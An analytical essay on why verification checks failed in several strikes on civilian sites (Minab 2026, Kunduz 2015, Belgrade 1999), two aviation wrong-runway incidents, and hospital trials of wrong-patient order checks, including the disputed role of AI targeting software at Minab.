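There is good evidence that the missiles were American. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base beside the school that day, and weapons experts found that fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* points out that no other country in the war is known to use Tomahawks. The US military's preliminary inquiry concluded that American forces were probably responsible, although President Trump has suggested that Iran was to blame.

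### A military label on a school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and its building had once been part of that base. Satellite pictures from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The watchtowers were gone, the walls were blue and pink, and a sports field covered the asphalt. In pictures from December 2025, dozens of people seem to be playing in the yard, according to Antena 3's *CNN*.

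Nobody had updated the target record. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the US military with intelligence, still listed the building as part of the base. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used the DIA's data to create coordinates for the strike. The record had the right location but the wrong description, so checking the coordinates against it would not have revealed the error.

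The military label was still correct for the buildings next door. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). Good intelligence about the base could therefore have seemed to confirm that the whole compound, including the school, was a target.

One analyst had noticed the change in 2019, but the note went into a tool with no link to the official target database, as The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed* explains. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Reviewers looked at the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

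The same article cites a New York Times finding that the military had used seven-year-old imagery. A picture from about 2019 should already have shown a school, since an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). If the imagery really was that old, the planners could have found the mistake without a newer picture by comparing the one they had with the label, which was probably older.

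### The reviews before a strike

American doctrine requires targeting officers to keep target data current and to review all the available intelligence, not simply accept the label in a database. Military lawyers also review targets, and they would have removed this one if anyone had identified it as a school. But the legal review was a shared-source check, and a lawyer who works from the DIA's label can't discover that the label is wrong.

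A further process, called target vetting, checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is optional, though a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it isn't clear whether anyone requested vetting. In July a letter from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) said the school had been on "lists of verified targets".

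People would normally review the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they noticed something odd, they would ask for software to compare satellite pictures from different dates, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. But reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to notice anything odd. The software check, though stronger, could catch changes only at sites the reviewers had flagged. If reviewers flag 20% of the sites that have changed and the software catches 95% of those, the two checks together catch only 19%.

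Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have looked at the site differently, because their reviews start by mapping the civilians and civilian buildings around a target, rather than by checking whether the place matches its military record. These reviews had become routine but were not compulsory. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of the staff who did them, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No such specialist reviewed Minab, and the Los Angeles Times reported that it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts.

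The military also keeps a no-strike list of protected places, such as schools, hospitals and mosques. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre, told the Associated Press (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed*, 2026) that people there knew the list was out of date, and that the staff cuts had stopped work on updating it. It remains unclear whether the school was on the list. Another official said the people who developed the target did not know the building was a school.

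### Warnings about old intelligence

In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had approved targets despite warnings that the intelligence was years old. Its three sources said the warnings were part of the software the military uses to develop targets (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). A senior officer had to approve each flagged target before it could go on the strike list. Two of the sources said commanders had ignored the warnings for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

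US officials neither confirmed nor denied this account, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Moving a record to a newer system doesn't update its contents, and the old intelligence reportedly came from both the 1980s database and the AI-based system meant to replace it.

The alerts measured how old a record was, not whether it was wrong. Suppose 500 fixed sites carry an alert and five of them have become civilian buildings. An officer who overrides every alert will be right 99% of the time, and the strike list will still contain five wrong targets. An age alert can prevent a mistake only if it leads someone to look at the site.

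Analysts had thousands of records to update before the war. They started with the targets they thought most dangerous to American forces, many of them mobile, and left fixed sites such as the Minab compound until later. This order made some sense, because a missile launcher can move within hours. But a fixed building's use can also change, and a target's danger to American forces gives little indication of the danger that striking it poses to civilians.

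Time was short partly because American forces chose to hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If an analyst needed half an hour to compare a recent picture of each target with its record, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about three days for 21 analysts working eight hours a day. Difficult sites would take longer, but a smaller first wave would have needed fewer checks.

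### The dispute over AI

Central Command used the Maven Smart System to plan the campaign. This software, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps officers choose targets and organise strikes. It includes Anthropic's Claude.

Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says commanders can use the combined system to generate lists of targets and rank them by importance. But Albergotti says the language model scans and summarises documents, and that the technology is a long way from making targeting decisions.

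Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people for the strike. They say the base would have been on a list that the US had compiled over decades, while the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Analysts had missed the school or failed to record it. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the mistake, because a closer comparison of satellite pictures or an internet search would have revealed the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings.

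Early reports from inside the government supported the same conclusion. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation later gave AI a larger share of the blame. They told reporters that the site had been entered into Maven with its old military classification, and that Maven had recommended it as a target for the first day. Lists of proposed targets that used to take hours to prepare had taken several minutes. Some Central Command staff also relied too heavily on the software and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this.

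If Maven didn't check for outdated records, it would have raised no warning about them for the school or for any genuine military target, so the lack of a warning couldn't help staff tell the two apart. Relying on it would be an unusual form of automation bias, because staff would be trusting a check that didn't exist.

Just Security raises the related possibility that the software had "laundered" the old mistake. An officer might ask when somebody last checked a target in a database, but take the same target for a fresh conclusion if a modern system recommends it. This is plausible, but confirming it would require evidence of what officers saw on their screens and how they understood it.

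The claim that staff expected Maven to warn them is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that commanders had overridden warnings. Perhaps the alerts appeared in a different program, or the commanders dismissed them before other staff saw the target, but this is unclear from the published accounts.

Much of the argument confuses the source of the error with the reason nobody caught it. AI almost certainly didn't create the false label, which was years older than the software's role in the campaign. The stronger charge against Maven is that it let Central Command prepare targets faster than people could check them. But the software didn't force anyone to use the time it saved on more targets. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming first attack, and commanders could have spent some of the saved time looking at recent pictures.

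Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the military's early AI work, accepts parts of both arguments. He told reporters that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and also warned that relying on machines could cut short human review.

After the strike, Palantir added a function that checks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. This suggests an automated check was technically possible, although its value depends on the sources it uses. Some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps. Public maps can be wrong, but they would be more independent than another military database that had inherited the same label.

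### The death toll and the unpublished report

Reports of the number killed vary, partly because Iran restricted foreign journalists and shut down the internet.

| Source of the count | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars, a group that tracks casualties in conflicts | 157 named, up to 168 in total | 123 named |
| Minab's general prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Iranian officials, quoted by Reuters in May | More than 175 | Not given separately |
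| Iranian state media, quoted by CNN in July | 182 | 168 |

Airwars provides the best evidence because it identified victims by name. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the prosecutor's full figures, which are close to Airwars's and include an unborn child. The Associated Press says state media first gave 168 as the total, so whoever later reported 168 children may have mistaken the total for the number of children.

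In March, a journalist quoted in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* questioned the early Iranian figures, asking why a girls' school would have 65 boys in it. The school taught boys and girls in separate areas.

The number of missiles also remains uncertain. Officials told reporters that two had hit the building and its grounds. Just Security describes three strikes, the second on a prayer room where the principal had moved the children. The Associated Press could not establish the number. The number matters because a gap between missiles might have given somebody a chance to look at the site again.

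Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would lead an investigation. The general submitted a first version of the report in April, and Central Command has held it since, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Cohen's sources say the military also never ordered the detailed DIA review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that review. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Hegseth's advisers told colleagues in October that the Pentagon would hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, but that nobody had made a final decision on timing.

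Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Just Security's analysis, which relied on the preliminary findings, argued more cautiously that an honest mistake based on an old record would lack the intent that a war crime requires, but could still be dereliction of duty under American military law. If commanders did override warnings, what they knew about this site matters much more.

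### Kunduz: a description that displaced the coordinates

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship attacked a trauma centre run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. An AC-130 circles its target and fires from one side. The US military later published a long, partly censored report on the attack.

Taliban fighters had captured Kunduz a few days before the strike. Afghan special forces wanted to retake the headquarters of their country's intelligence service and asked an American team for air support. The Afghans supplied the correct coordinates, and the Americans passed them to the aircraft.

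When the crew entered the coordinates, the aircraft's sensors pointed to an open field more than 300 metres from the headquarters. The crew had moved several miles further out because they believed someone had fired a missile at them, and the aiming system was less accurate at that distance. They had good reason to doubt the result, because their target was a building.

The crew then searched for a building that fitted the ground team's description of a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate. The nearest large building was the hospital, about 400 metres from the headquarters, and the crew found these features there. But many large compounds have a wall, several buildings and a gate, so the match was weak evidence that this was the right one.

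The American commander on the ground could see neither building. He and the crew both spoke of "the building", but the crew meant the hospital, while he answered their questions using what the Afghans had told him about the headquarters. Each answer that roughly fitted the hospital made the crew more confident, although nobody had confirmed which building they were looking at.

When the aircraft later moved closer, the aiming system pointed correctly to the intelligence headquarters. This should have exposed the mistake, since the fault that had sent the sensors to the field was gone. The crew still targeted the hospital because it matched the description. They had used that description to choose the building, so checking the building against it again was bound to give the same answer.

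They also saw no hostile activity at the hospital, but they gave this too little weight once they expected to see the headquarters. The investigation found that they couldn't make out any sign of a hospital in the dark. MSF says the building was brightly lit and had the charity's flags on its roof. Both may be true, because crews' night sensors don't necessarily show colours or lettering as a person on the ground would see them.

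The crew had more reason to trust the coordinates than the description. Correct coordinates lead to one spot, and the crew could have tested the cause of the error on this flight by entering them again from closer in. The description fitted at least two compounds from any distance. When the coordinates and description disagreed, the crew could have held fire and asked the ground team to mark the target, or had someone compare the coordinates of the building in their sights with those the Afghans had supplied.

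### Why the no-strike list didn't protect the hospital

MSF had given its coordinates to the US military, most recently on 29 September, and the hospital was on the no-strike list. But the aircraft took off 69 minutes early to answer an urgent call, without the usual crew briefing or the list on board. An electronic fault then stopped the aircraft from sending video or exchanging messages, so headquarters couldn't send the list during the flight or see what the crew saw.

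The last chance to catch the mistake came about a minute before firing, when the crew told their headquarters at Bagram Airfield that they were about to attack and gave the hospital's coordinates. Staff at Bagram had the no-strike list but didn't notice that the coordinates matched an entry on it. They also believed that troops on the ground needed immediate help.

A no-strike list works only if somebody compares it with the place the weapons will hit. Checking the planned target in Kunduz wouldn't have helped, because it was an intelligence headquarters, which wasn't a protected site. Staff had to check the coordinates the crew radioed, and a minute is very little time to search a long list by eye. Software could make the comparison almost instantly and warn of any protected site within, say, 100 metres. In a crowded city it would raise many alarms about legitimate targets near hospitals,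 but staff would find it hard to dismiss a warning that the aim point was the hospital itself.

The attack began at 2:08 am. MSF reached an American officer by telephone at 2:20. The call was the best evidence anyone had received that night, because it came from people inside the building. But headquarters and the ground commander did not understand the mistake until 2:37, after the aircraft had stopped firing.

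The military disciplined 16 people. It concluded that the attack broke the laws of war but was not a war crime, because nobody had intended to strike a hospital. MSF objected to the military judging its own conduct and asked for an independent investigation.

### Belgrade: an address worked out from another street

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, about 300 metres away. Just Security mentions reports that blamed an outdated map. CIA director George Tenet gave Congress a fuller explanation that July.

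The CIA had proposed the target and knew its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2. To find the building, an intelligence officer used a land navigation method that compares addresses on one street with those on another. For example, if number 20 on one street is 200 metres from a junction, someone might assume that number 20 on a parallel street is also about 200 metres along. That estimate could be several buildings out if the second street starts its numbering elsewhere or has larger plots.

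Tenet said the method could help find a general area but was totally unsuitable for aiming bombs. The method led the officer to the embassy. The resulting coordinates were precise and gave no sign that they came from a guess about house numbers. The satellite-guided bombs hit the chosen building.

The officer's colleagues could have repeated the calculation from the same addresses and got the same answer, so a better test would have been to find independent evidence of which building the arms agency used. Another intelligence officer suspected that the agency was somewhere else and told colleagues before the attack, but those doubts never reached the senior managers who might have stopped it. This second officer didn't know that the building was an embassy, and warned only that the strike might miss the agency.

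### Several databases and one missing address

Reviewers checked whether the chosen building was a protected site, but several intelligence and military databases still listed the Chinese embassy at its old address. The embassy had moved from the old part of the city to New Belgrade in 1996. The databases matched because nobody had entered the new address in any of them.

The databases' agreement would have been stronger evidence if they had drawn on separate reports. Suppose each of three databases misses 10% of protected buildings. If their gaps are unrelated, all three will miss only one building in 1,000. If they all depend on the same reports of new addresses, all three will miss the same one building in ten.

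The reviewers' search also couldn't distinguish a location with no protected building from one whose protected building was missing from the records. To know how reliable an empty result is, somebody has to test the database on protected buildings whose addresses they already know, preferably ones whose occupants moved there from another address.

Tenet said that satellite pictures showed no flag, seal or other marking to identify the building as an embassy. American diplomats had visited it several times since the move, so people in the US government knew where the embassy was, but none of them took part in the review. China's government did not accept that the bombing was a mistake.

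### Which check would have exposed each mistake

The planners of the Minab strike trusted a record and didn't look hard enough at the building it described. The crew in Kunduz looked at a building but didn't compare it with the coordinates they had received. The Belgrade reviewers consulted several records, but the same address was missing from all of them. So a check that would have prevented one of these strikes might not have prevented another.

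| Check | Minab | Kunduz | Belgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the aim point with the target's recorded coordinates | Passes | Exposes the mistake | Passes |
| Examine pictures of the building | Exposes the mistake | Passes, at night from the aircraft | Passes |
| Compare the aim point with the list of protected sites | Unclear | Exposes the mistake | Passes |
| Ask somebody who knows the building | Exposes the mistake | Exposes the mistake | Exposes the mistake |

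The first check misses the error in Belgrade because the recorded coordinates were wrong. Pictures were decisive only in Minab, where a playground and painted walls distinguished the school from a military building. An embassy can look much like an office, and the crew in Kunduz had already looked at the building and convinced themselves it was the target.

Asking somebody who knew the building would have caught the mistake in all three places, but this is often impractical in a war. A call to a school or a neighbour could reveal the planned attack, and people nearby may have reasons to lie. Planners can still get some of this knowledge without contacting anyone near the target. In Minab they could have searched for the school's online presence, and in Belgrade they could have consulted American diplomats who had been inside the embassy. In Kunduz, MSF had already supplied its location, and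 headquarters had it on file when the crew read out the hospital's coordinates.

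## An airliner that lined up with a taxiway: San Francisco 2017

Shortly before midnight on 7 July 2017, the pilots of Air Canada flight 759 were about to land at San Francisco on a taxiway, a strip that aircraft use to get to and from the runways. Four airliners were waiting on it. The pilots asked about lights on what they thought was their runway, and the controller correctly told them that the runway was clear. As in Kunduz, where the American commander answered the crew's questions by describing a building they weren't looking at, the answer was about a different place from the one the pilots were looking at.

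The Airbus A320 had 140 people on board. Its pilots broke off the landing, but the aircraft sank to about 60 feet above the ground as it passed over the second airliner in the queue, whose tail was 55 feet high. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Taxiway Overflight, Air Canada Flight 759* (2018). The board's investigators estimated from security video that the two aircraft were 10 to 20 feet apart. One board member wrote that more than 1,000 people had been at risk.

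### Two strips of light

San Francisco's airport has two parallel runways called 28L and 28R, left and right from a landing pilot's view. Taxiway C lies to the right of 28R. On most nights, a crew cleared to land on 28R sees two lit runways and lands on the right one. That night the airport had closed 28L at 11 pm for construction and turned off its lights, so the two lit strips were 28R and the taxiway. The captain mistook 28R for 28L and the taxiway for 28R.

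Choosing the right-hand strip had always worked before. The captain had never seen 28L dark, and the first officer had landed there two nights earlier, about 18 minutes before that night's closure. But the cue depended on what lay beside the target, so once 28L went dark, choosing the right-hand strip led to the taxiway.

The waiting aircraft made the taxiway look more like a runway. Their lights formed a straight line, and two had wingspans of about 200 feet, the width of 28R, so their wingtip lights resembled the lights along a runway's edges. But the taxiway had green lights along its centre, where a runway has white ones, and it had no approach lights. The pilots later remembered seeing green lights.

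The captain also seems to have used the lights beside 28R that show pilots whether they are too high or too low. These probably looked normal, because the aircraft was descending at about the right angle, but they couldn't show whether it was heading for the runway or the parallel taxiway.

The crew had received two notices of the runway closure, one on page 8 of a 27-page flight package and the other in the middle of a 14-line message in capital letters. In one interview, the captain said they had discussed the closure before departure but expected to land before it began. The flight was due to land three minutes after the closure began, and it left late. A flashing white "X" marked the closed runway, but it faced aircraft approaching that runway, and neither pilot saw it.

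### A true answer about a different strip

| Time (pm) | Height | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11:55:45 | 300 feet | The crew reports lights on the runway and asks for confirmation that it can land |
| 11:55:52 | 200 feet | The controller confirms that it can |
| 11:55:59 | 150 feet | The captain of the first waiting aircraft asks, "where is that guy going?" |
| 11:56:03 | 100 feet | The same captain says, "he's on the taxiway", as the Airbus passes over him |
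| 11:56:05 | 89 feet | The crew increases power to climb away |
| 11:56:07 | 60 feet | The Airbus passes over the second waiting aircraft |
| 11:56:09 | 130 feet | The controller tells the crew to abandon the landing |

The controller's answer included "There's no one on runway two eight right but you." He had looked along the runway just before the question and looked again before replying. The runway was empty, but the last two words were wrong because the Air Canada flight wasn't heading for it.

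When the crew mentioned lights on "the runway", they meant the strip in front of them, which they believed was 28R. The controller answered about the real 28R. The crew made the same mistake as the two speakers in Kripke's example, who said "Jones" while looking at Smith.

Asking whether the runway is clear can't detect an aircraft lined up with the wrong strip, because 28R would have been empty either way. By Bayes' rule, if a crew is 90% likely to be lined up with its runway before asking, it is still 90% likely after hearing that the runway is clear, since right and wrong targets pass this check equally often. The question is a good way to find out whether something is blocking the runway, but the crew needed to know whether the strip ahead was the runway.

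The controller's answer became useful when the crew compared it with what they could see. If there were aircraft lights on the strip ahead and no aircraft on 28R, the strip ahead wasn't 28R. The first officer said that after the controller's reply he thought "something was not right", but only 13 seconds passed between the reply and the decision to climb. He had called the tower at least 38 seconds after the captain asked him to, because the frequency was busy with one controller handling both landing aircraft and ground traffic.

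"Are we lined up with 28R?" would have been a better question, since the answer depends on the aircraft's position. But the controller might still have said yes. His display had predicted a landing on 28R and showed the aircraft slightly to the right of the runway's centreline, which he considered normal for this approach. The aircraft's alignment was also hard to judge from the tower at night.

The pilots on the taxiway had a much better view. The first captain's question confused the controller because the captain identified neither himself nor the aircraft he meant. His next message identified the taxiway as the Airbus's actual target, but by then the Airbus was passing over him. The crew of the second aircraft switched on its lights, which lit up the taxiway and the airliner in front. NTSB investigators think one or more of these late signs prompted the Air Canada crew to climb. The Air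 Canada pilots couldn't say what made them climb, and said they never saw the aircraft below.

### Expectation bias

The NTSB defines expectation bias as a tendency to perceive things as one expects them to be. Its report also uses the term for confirmation bias, so there the term covers both misreading a cue and failing to look for contrary cues.

The captain noticed lights running across the strip and took them for an aircraft on runway 28R. They were probably the yellow lights that warn taxiing pilots to stop before a runway. His mistake explains why the crew asked about lights on the runway, rather than whether they were approaching the runway.

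The first officer should have checked the captain's choice of runway independently, but he had been looking down to enter settings, including one that the captain had requested late in the approach. By the time he looked up, the aircraft was already lined up with the taxiway. He assumed that the captain had chosen correctly, so his check relied partly on the captain's judgement.

Both pilots were tired. It was almost 3 am in Toronto, where they were based, and the captain had been awake for more than 19 hours. The NTSB concluded that fatigue probably contributed to the mistake and made it harder for them to correct.

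Expectation bias is easy to blame after an accident because almost any missed sign seems to fit it. The best evidence for it here comes from a Delta crew that landed on 28R four minutes earlier, when the same four aircraft were on the taxiway. The Delta pilots were also unsure which strip was the runway, but they knew that 28L was closed, and they checked their position against their navigation guidance. At about 300 feet they saw "28R" painted on the surface. Their landing suggests that better information could overcome the confusing view, but it doesn't show how much knowing about the closure helped and how much the guidance did.

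The cockpit recording might have shown what the Air Canada pilots expected and when they began to doubt it. But the recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and the aircraft flew for about 40 more hours before senior Air Canada officials learned how serious the incident was.

### Why the guidance was off

Runway 28R has a transmitter that sends a radio signal along its centreline. An aircraft tuned to the signal can show its pilots how far left or right of the centreline they are. This check would have distinguished the runway from the taxiway, because the signal comes from 28R regardless of how the lights look from the air.

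Air Canada's procedure was to approach by eye and use the signal as a backup. This was the only approach in the airline's A320 database for which pilots had to enter a radio frequency by hand. United Airlines had created the approach, and the approach's data didn't include the frequency. The instruction to enter it was in the middle of a paragraph on the second page of the chart. The first officer missed the instruction, and the captain, who was supposed to check the settings, didn't notice that the frequency was missing.

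Entering the frequency might not have been enough, because one of the pilots also had to press a button to show the guidance on their main displays, and the procedure for this approach didn't require that step. On their second attempt to land, the first officer suggested setting the frequency, the captain agreed, and they landed normally. Air Canada later changed the procedure so that pilots use the flight computer's guidance to line up with the runway.

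### The right kind of lights at the wrong airport

On 12 January 2014, the crew of Southwest Airlines flight 4013 had this kind of guidance available but stopped looking at it. The Boeing 737 was flying from Chicago to Branson Airport in Missouri but landed after dark at a smaller airport six miles to the north, on a runway about half as long as Branson's. The aircraft stopped about 300 feet before the end of the pavement, and nobody was hurt.

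The pilots had picked out the smaller airport by its beacon and bright runway lights, and they told investigators that its runway's direction had also misled them, according to the Los Angeles Times (2014). Runways are numbered by compass direction, so these two, numbered 12 and 14, pointed within roughly 20 degrees of each other. The crew could tell from the lights and direction that they had found a runway, but not that it was Branson's.

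A controller made the mistake more likely by telling the crew that Branson was at eleven o'clock and 15 miles away, which fitted the smaller airport better. Branson was at ten o'clock and almost 20 miles away. The captain answered "field in sight", meaning he could see the airport. The controller then passed the flight to Branson's tower, which cleared it to land on runway 14. As in San Francisco, the clearance was correct for the intended runway, but the aircraft was heading for the wrong place, in this case the smaller airport.

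According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the crew had programmed the approach and drawn rings 5 and 10 miles around Branson on their displays. A glance at the displays would have shown that the lights ahead were in the wrong place, but once the pilots thought they could see Branson, they navigated by eye. After landing, the captain told the tower that they were apparently at the wrong airport.

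### Alerts that follow the aircraft

Automated alerts avoid the problem with the crew's question because they use the aircraft's position. Honeywell already sold a cockpit system that could warn of a taxiway landing, but the Air Canada aircraft didn't have it. When Honeywell simulated the flight with the system installed, a voice called out "Caution Taxiway, Caution Taxiway" at 235 feet, just before the controller's reply and roughly 14 seconds before the crew began to climb.

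The NTSB recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) require cockpit alerts that warn pilots landing at busier airports when they are not lined up with a runway. The board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, supported the recommendation but called it redundant, since airliners already carry equipment that shows whether they are lined up. In San Francisco, however, that equipment depended on a setting that both pilots had overlooked, and an alert that needs no setting for each approach would still have worked.

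Controllers also needed a warning, because San Francisco's tower had a system that tracked aircraft near the ground and warned of runway collisions, but not of taxiway landings. In 2011 the FAA had rejected an NTSB recommendation to add such warnings to a similar system, arguing that they would make the runway alerts less reliable. But in Seattle tests in February 2018, a system with taxiway warnings gave an alarm when an aircraft came within 20 seconds or 3,000 feet of landing on a taxiway, and there were no false alarms. At the Air Canada flight's speed of about 250 feet a second, a warning at 3,000 feet would have left about 12 seconds for the controller to radio the crew and for the crew to respond.

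This software, called ASDE-X Taxiway Arrival Prediction, uses radar and other sensors to predict where an arriving aircraft will land. It works without information about which runway the pilots intend to use, since an airliner should never land on a taxiway. By March 2023 the FAA had installed it at 43 airports, according to AIN (2023).

The software can't detect a pilot who lines up with the wrong runway. Approach Runway Verification, which the FAA announced in March 2024, covers some of these cases. It is part of the system controllers use to track flights, and the FAA says it gives them a visual and audible alert when an aircraft isn't lined up with its assigned runway. Engineers have to adapt it to each airport. For one airport, the FAA lists alerts for a closed runway, a taxiway and the wrong airport, but not for an aircraft lined up with the wrong one of two open runways.

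The first 13 airports on the FAA's list included the one where Southwest 4013 landed by mistake. The FAA reported that the system was in 85 control towers by about March 2025. Its alerts still have to arrive in time, and in 2014 the controllers' radar lost aircraft near Branson below about 2,200 to 2,600 feet. Branson's own tower had no radar.

The FAA also tries to correct pilots' expectations before they see the airport. Its *Arrival Alert Notices (AAN)* describes the approach pictures that the agency publishes for airports where crews have lined up wrongly before. A picture could show pilots that a taxiway looks like a runway, but a standard one wouldn't show that a runway had closed that night.

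The FAA counted 1,641 wrong-surface events between October 2016 and the end of 2022, and 83% of them didn't involve commercial aircraft, Gizmodo reports. About 280 did, or roughly 45 a year.

The number of landings the alerts have prevented is harder to establish. The FAA says the taxiway software helped prevent more than 50 between 2018 and early 2023, and Axios' *Airports get new tech to prevent off-runway landings* (2023) reports that the software had produced eight alerts in 2023 by early March. Some of those pilots might have corrected themselves without help, as the Air Canada crew did four seconds before the controller told them to climb. The US Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Safety* found that the FAA hadn't assessed how effective the underlying ASDE-X radar system was. To measure the benefit of the taxiway alerts, the FAA would need to estimate how many of the pilots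 would have landed on the taxiway without a warning.

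## Orders entered for the wrong patient: randomised trials of identity checks

Researchers can measure how many errors a check prevents more easily in hospitals than at airports. Airliners seldom line up with a taxiway instead of a runway, but doctors enter millions of electronic orders for drugs, scans and blood tests, and researchers can give a check to some doctors and not to others. An order entered for the wrong patient may have the right drug and dose for the intended patient, but it is in another person's record.

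Some of these mistakes happen because two patients share a name. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, describe a man who lost a healthy kidney because he had the same name as the patient who needed the operation. In another of their cases, staff let a patient in cardiac arrest die because somebody had accidentally opened the wrong record and they followed another patient's "do not resuscitate" order.

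### Counting the errors that doctors correct themselves

An automated measure called retract-and-reorder finds likely wrong-patient orders in a hospital's computer logs, so it doesn't depend on staff reporting their own mistakes. It counts each time a clinician places an order for one patient, cancels it within 10 minutes, and places the same order for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. For example, a doctor might order an antibiotic for Mr Hall at 2:00, cancel it at 2:03 and order it for Mr Hill at 2:04.

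Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) tested the measure in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* by asking clinicians about events it had flagged, soon after they happened. Of 223 events, 170 (76.2%) were orders for the wrong patient. Some of the others were coincidences, as when a doctor cancels a duplicate order and then places the same order for the next patient. The team estimated that clinicians at four hospitals had placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009.

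The interviews also changed the accepted explanation of these errors. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that interruptions caused 80.6% of the errors in the interviews. A doctor with the right record open might open a second one to answer a colleague's question, then forget to switch back before placing the next order. Only 10.6% of the errors came from clicking on the neighbouring name in a list, which surveys had suggested was the main cause.

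The measure misses any error that the clinician who placed the order doesn't notice within 10 minutes, including errors that a pharmacist catches later or that reach the patient. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* that nobody knows what share of all wrong-patient orders the measure detects.

This matters when researchers use the measure to judge a check. Suppose doctors place 200 orders for the wrong patient, notice 160 of them within minutes and miss 40. A check that prevents 60 of the errors they would have noticed anyway cuts the count by about 38%, from 160 to 100, but the 40 missed orders still go ahead. Spector and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that near misses have the same causes as errors that harm patients. Near misses are also up to 100 times as common, which gives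 trials enough events to detect a difference. That is a good reason to use the measure, but a check may still work best on the errors that are easiest to notice.

### Confirming a name or entering it again

Between December 2010 and June 2011, Adelman and colleagues tested two checks in a randomised trial of 4,028 clinicians. One group saw an alert to confirm the patient's identity. Another had to re-enter identifying details, such as the patient's initials, before placing orders. A control group had neither check. The trial covered 901,776 ordering sessions, each a series of orders that one clinician placed for one patient.

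The confirmation alert reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and re-entering the details reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%). For rare events, a 40% cut in the odds means about 40% fewer events. The confidence intervals don't overlap, which is good evidence that re-entry worked better.

A doctor can click to confirm without reading the name, especially if she is sure she has the right record open. To enter the patient's initials, she has to recall them or look them up. If she takes them from memory or her own notes, the check can catch the error, because the initials of the patient she has in mind will usually differ from those in the wrong record.

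A clinician asked to re-enter a patient's initials and year of birth can copy them from the screen. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a similar system in which the alert covered about three-quarters of the screen but left the top of the record visible, so a clinician could read both details there. Copying them makes re-entry a shared-source check, as it was for the agent that pasted a volume's name into a confirmation form.

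Some hospitals also add a check digit to each patient's record number. Software calculates this digit from the others, so it can usually detect a mistyped number. The check digit doesn't help a doctor who has opened the wrong record, because that record's number is valid too.

Another approach is to check the patient's condition instead of the name. AHRQ PSNet (2015) describes an alert that required doctors to enter a diagnosis that fitted the drug ordered. A doctor who orders a diabetes drug in the wrong record may notice the mistake when she sees that the patient doesn't have diabetes. William Galanter and colleagues tested the alert and reported in 2013 that it had intercepted 32 wrong-patient orders in about 127,000 alerts, or one in 4,000. The check is more independent than re-entering a name, but it can't separate two patients with the same illness, and it is little help with drugs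 such as painkillers that almost anyone might need.

### Limiting doctors to one open record

Letting doctors open only one patient record at a time might prevent mistakes made while switching between records. US federal safety guidance recommended this limit in 2016, based mostly on expert opinion. Adelman and others were already testing it in a randomised trial, published as *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019). They limited 1,669 clinicians in New York to one open record and allowed 1,687 others to have up to four open.

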